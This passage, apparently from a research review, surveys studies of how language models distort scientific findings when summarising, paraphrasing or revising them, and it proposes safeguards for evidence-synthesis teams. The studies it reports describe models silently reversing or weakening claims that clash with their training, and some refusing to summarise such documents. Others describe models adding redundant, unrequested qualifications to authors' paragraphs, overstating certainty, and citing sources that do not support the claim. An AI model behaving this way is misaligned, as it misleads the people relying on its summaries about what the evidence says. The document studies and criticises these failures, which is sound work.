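These counts exaggerate the difference between the two directions. The abstracts had 80 restricted conclusions and only 20 broad ones, so the models had four times as many opportunities to broaden as to narrow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the restricted conclusions (18%) and narrowed 3 of the broad ones (15%), which shows no clear preference. Llama 3.3 70B broadened 89% and narrowed 10%, so the unequal opportunities don't explain its bias toward broadening.

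Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in most models. Across the models that received both prompts, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one. The accuracy prompt did not explain what counted as an inaccuracy, and a model could broaden a conclusion without stating anything it had reason to treat as false.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Other human writers, such as university press officers, might do worse than these experts.

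The study measured the scope of claims, not their certainty. Many of the broadened conclusions still contained "may" or "suggests", so a program that counted hedges would have missed the change. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and other trials may have supported some of them. In later work on general statements, Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse such statements in summaries because the models overrate how credible the statements are.

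### Certainty after paraphrasing

In a later study that measured certainty directly, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewritten sentence with the original, without being told which was which, and judged whether one sounded more certain.

Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. When the prompt asked for the style of *The New York Times*, the range rose to between 44.3% and 75.3%, partly because some models replaced cautious verbs with ones such as "discovered". Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one radiology report, lung disease was one possible explanation for an unusual finding, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

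Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. In the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A review in which one model extracts a finding, another combines it with others and a third summarises the result could therefore add certainty at several points.

The totals include slight changes, which people often disagree about. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was low (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual did, so the overall direction is more trustworthy than the judgement of any one sentence. The study also supports only part of what Peters and Chin-Yee found, because it tested mostly different models on single sentences and measured a different property.

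The two studies had different results for one possible remedy, lowering the model's temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most probable next token, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token increased changes in certainty. A low temperature may help with scope but not certainty, or its effect may depend on the model.

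### Revisions that add doubt

Models can also weaken claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. The papers first appeared before ChatGPT's release, so their authors could not have used it. A thirteenth model then counted the qualifications that had no support in the paragraph and recorded what happened to each claim.

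| Text | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words of results analysis | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how cautious the models were, even when the evidence stayed the same. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used. These qualifications returned when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy, and were most common when it named the concerns of a likely reviewer.

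Some of the caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared the full papers with the revisions GPT-6-astra made when the prompt mentioned a reviewer's concerns. They agreed that it had retracted 18 of the claims they checked, and both considered 13 of those retractions warranted and one unnecessary. But both also judged 36 of 60 qualifications added by three models to be redundant. The models had only one paragraph of each paper, so they could not have checked its claims against the full results. They may have recognised the kinds of explanation that authors often give without testing.

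AI reviewers responded more favorably to the qualifications than people did. When another model deleted them, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points on a 10-point scale. In a small study, four human readers found GPT-6-astra's qualified paragraphs harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in which models gave lower scores to hedged papers. The type of caution may explain the difference. Words such as "may" and "attempt to" weaken a claim without giving a reason, whereas many of the qualifications here specified what the results had not established. An AI reviewer might treat unexplained hedging as a sign of weak work and specific qualifications as a sign of care. The studies also used different models, and one used full papers while the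 other used single paragraphs.

### Claims that contradict what a model has learned

A model may also change a claim because the claim conflicts with its training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study at several institutions. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim models generally accept and the other made the opposite claim. The researchers then asked models to summarize the documents and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

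All the models were less faithful to claims they would normally reject. The gap was 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was faithful to 99% of the accepted claims and 66.7% of the opposing ones. Summaries were nearly always faithful on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where models are less likely to have learned a firm answer.

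The gap often grew when models reasoned before they summarised. Llama 3.1 70B's faithfulness to opposing claims fell from 69.6% to 54.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell to 10.3%, often because it described the document as satire or a thought experiment.

A refusal is easier for readers to notice than a summary that reverses a document's claim. On safety-related topics, including health misinformation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents and reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed it in 46.9%. An earlier version, from before a training stage called direct preference optimisation, had reversed only 6.2%. This stage teaches a model to favour one of two answers, and it may have taught Tulu to avoid repeating harmful claims, even in a summary.

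The unfaithfulness figures combine these reversals with refusals and milder changes, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claimed", so they do not measure how often silent alteration occurs. The documents were also invented, and many of the claims were well-known falsehoods that seldom appear in a systematic review.

The result could still matter for trials that overturn standard practice. Most of a model's training text may support the old treatment, so the model might weaken or reverse the new finding in its summary. The medical reversals that Tayebi Arasteh collected would be a good test, especially those published after a model's training data ended.

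### Whether a model's hedges reflect its confidence

When a model's summary contains "probably", the word may come from the original authors, from the model's uncertainty or from a habit of phrasing. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such words reflect the model's uncertainty, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

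The researchers let a hedge mean something different for each model. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. A hedge's meaning was the average of these shares over all the sentences that contained it. For example, if a model wrote "probably" in three sentences, and 90%, 80% and 70% of the other answers did not contradict them, then "probably" meant 0.8 for that model.

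An informative hedge should keep its meaning on new questions. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within one set of questions, but 0.12 to 0.29 when Liu and Cohan applied the meanings to a different set. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned what GPT-5 meant by "probably" in one subject could therefore badly misread it in another.

The models ranked their hedges more consistently, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Qwen3 32B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 across sets of questions, which fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Most other models showed a similar drop, though Qwen3 1.7B did not, so for most models the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge.

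Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of hedged wording and stated percentages but worsened the calibration of token probabilities.

Liu and Cohan measured confidence by consistency, so a memorised error would count as high confidence. Even if "probably" were perfectly calibrated, a reader could not tell from it whether the evidence deserved a moderate GRADE rating.

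### Conclusions drawn from several studies

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers. They took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each answer. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medicine does. The models could answer higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

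The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence, and models were worst at recognising an uncertain effect. The pattern remained when a second prompt instructed the models to summarise each study's design and patients and grade the evidence before answering. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings.

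The pattern could also arise because reviewers with very weak evidence often conclude that the effect is uncertain, an answer the models tended to avoid in general. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing strong and weak evidence among questions with the same correct answer. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, so they often lacked the details that had worried the reviewers.

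Polzak and colleagues also judged whether each study agreed with the review's answer, by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study agreed and 41.2% when none did. This gap is less dramatic than it looks, because the questions where every study agreed were ones that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly from each study separately.

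In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked seven models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. Three models, acting as judges, compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5. The table shows average scores for four of the seven models.

| Model | Title only | Memory, with step-by-step reasoning | All the correct abstracts | Abstracts found by search | Reversed abstracts |
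|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.17 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.31 | 0.98 |

The best score was 3.17. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 without reading any abstracts, so the evidence added only 0.27 points. Some of its score probably came from memory or from conclusions that sounded plausible for the title. The two highest-scoring models may also have had an advantage, because Gemini 2.5 Flash helped select the meta-analyses, keeping those whose conclusions it judged the abstracts to support, and o4-mini was one of the judges.

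In the last condition, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models drew fluent but false conclusions from them, and scored lower than they had with only the title. Ha and colleagues call this a failure to reject incorrect evidence, which is harsh, because the reversed abstracts agreed with one another and a model could have detected the problem only from prior knowledge or from numbers that no longer fitted the text. On an obscure question, a reviewer should generally trust a consistent set of studies over a vague memory.

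Unlike these models, the ones that Zahraei and colleagues tested often overrode their sources. One reason may be that some claims in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* were famous falsehoods, which are more familiar than the findings of a specialised meta-analysis. If so, models would override their sources most often on well-known topics and catch few errors on obscure ones. A direct test would need to use the same models for both kinds of claim.

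*MedMeta* also shows why similarity in wording is a poor measure of a summary's quality. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely two texts match in meaning, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's conclusions 0.855 when the abstracts were correct and 0.845 when they were reversed. "The drug reduces pain" and "the drug does not reduce pain" have nearly the same wording, so such a measure can miss a reversed finding, which is the most important error.

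Models can also cite sources that don't support their claims. Spitale and Germani describe an evaluation of 14 models that searched for sources and cited them. More than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the sources were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the sentence that cited them. Support fell by about 42% when the models made 150 searches instead of two.

### Safeguards before the synthesis

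A review team could give the model full papers instead of abstracts, which often omit why patients left and, as Thelwall found, can state results more firmly than discussions do. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In Polzak and colleagues' study, accuracy fell as the text got longer, though the longer texts may have come with harder questions. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, summaries of full articles still had much broader conclusions than the articles. Supplying only the methods and results may work better, since GPT-5 found far more contradictions when given relevant extracts than when given whole papers.

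Another safeguard is to extract the design, planned primary outcome, dropout and main result before the model reads the authors' conclusions. For the back-pain trial, the team would remove the abstract and discussion, have the model fill in a form, and compare the outcome with the registered plan. The 40 missing patients would appear on the form whatever the abstract claimed. Prompting models to look for spin before rating a treatment reduced the spin's effect, which is encouraging, but extracting these details first is untested.

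The team could also appraise each trial in a separate conversation and pass only the rating and its reasons to the model that writes the synthesis. This would prevent a confident conclusion from influencing both steps. Asking for an appraisal first is not enough, judging by Polzak and colleagues' second prompt. No one has tested whether a separate conversation works better, and models' risk-of-bias ratings are too inaccurate to use without human checks.

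A review team can test whether a model's rating of a trial depends on tone. The team writes a firm and a cautious version of the trial's conclusion and has the model rate the evidence several times with each. Suppose the averages are 7.4 and 6.2 out of 10, while repeated ratings of the same version differ by only 0.3. The gap is too large to be random variation, so a person should appraise that trial. Averaging the two ratings would not fix this, because both could be wrong.

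For this test, the team can adapt the instructions used by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who told the rewriting model to keep all numbers, citations, technical terms and named entities, add no information, and preserve the scope of each claim. Their experiment shows that a swap can expose sensitivity to tone, but swaps are untested as a routine check in reviews. A rating that stays the same is only partly reassuring, since a model that gives every trial a 7 would also pass. The team should therefore also change the evidence in some trials, for example by raising the number of dropouts, and confirm that the rating falls.

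### Checking the finished summary

The last safeguard is to compare the summary with its source. A model can do this, but it may approve a changed claim if the rest of the text has changed too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one word or phrase in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, first with the rest of the passage unchanged and then with the rest reworded. In a third condition, the prompt listed what to check, including frequency, certainty, scope and cause. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the change.

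| Model | Original passage | Reworded passage | Reworded passage with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash identified one change from "often" to "always" in a reworded passage but approved it as "minor". It rejected the same passage when given the checklist. The models seem to have evaluated the overall message until the prompt specified that such details mattered.

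The checklist is the best-supported safeguard here, but its test had limitations. In a sample of 24 reworded passages, 20 may have contained other changes of meaning, so some of the effect may not come from the single altered sentence. Kaliutau also did not include honest paraphrases in the test, so the checklist might reject many good summaries. One warning sign is that GLM 5.3 Flash, using the checklist, rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

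A checklist for summaries could include more specific questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six about certainty, such as whether the summary omits a hedge or presents a preliminary finding as established. These questions test whether a summary matches its source, so the team still needs the earlier appraisal to catch overstated results in the source itself.

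For reviews that use GRADE, once people have approved a rating, a program could insert the standard sentence for that rating. The model would not choose between "reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce", so its wording could not change the strength of the claim. This is untested too, and it would work only if the rating were right.

### Guidance from evidence-synthesis organisations

On 11 November 2025, four organisations that produce or support research reviews published a joint statement on AI, according to NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*. They were Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

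The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* allows authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. People must oversee its use, and authors must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. Authors are accountable for the content, methods and findings of their review, according to the version in Cochrane's database of reviews (Flemyng et al., 2025).

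These rules cover far more than writing style. A model makes a judgement when it rates risk of bias, and also when it chooses between "reduces" and "may reduce". A team that followed the statement would report both uses and have evidence that the model could do each task. The studies above suggest that this evidence should come from the same model, prompt and type of text the team uses, because all three can change the result.

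The statement builds on RAISE, a set of recommendations for the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. Cochrane describes it as a shared standard for the four organisations. RAISE is still changing. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, summarises a version from April 2026.

Cochrane issued guidance in March 2026 on using AI at each stage of a review, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*. It has also chosen two tools from 48 submissions for a study of how AI can support reviewers' work. Taking part in the study does not mean Cochrane endorses either tool.
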